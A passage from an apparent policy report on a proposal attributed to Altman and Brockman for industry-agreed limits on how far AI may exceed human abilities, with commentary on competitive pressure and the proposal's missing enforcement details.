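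The most ambitious call for restraint came on November 30, when Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and loosen them as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men would measure progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

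Altman and Brockman say the September pause put OpenAI at a real disadvantage to its competitors, and that without shared rules, cautious developers will fall behind. Merck had the same problem in 1990, when it limited its drug prices on its own. Their complaint suggests that OpenAI worried more about its rivals than about an order from the US government.

But the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. Until someone settles those points, a developer can endorse the idea without slowing down.
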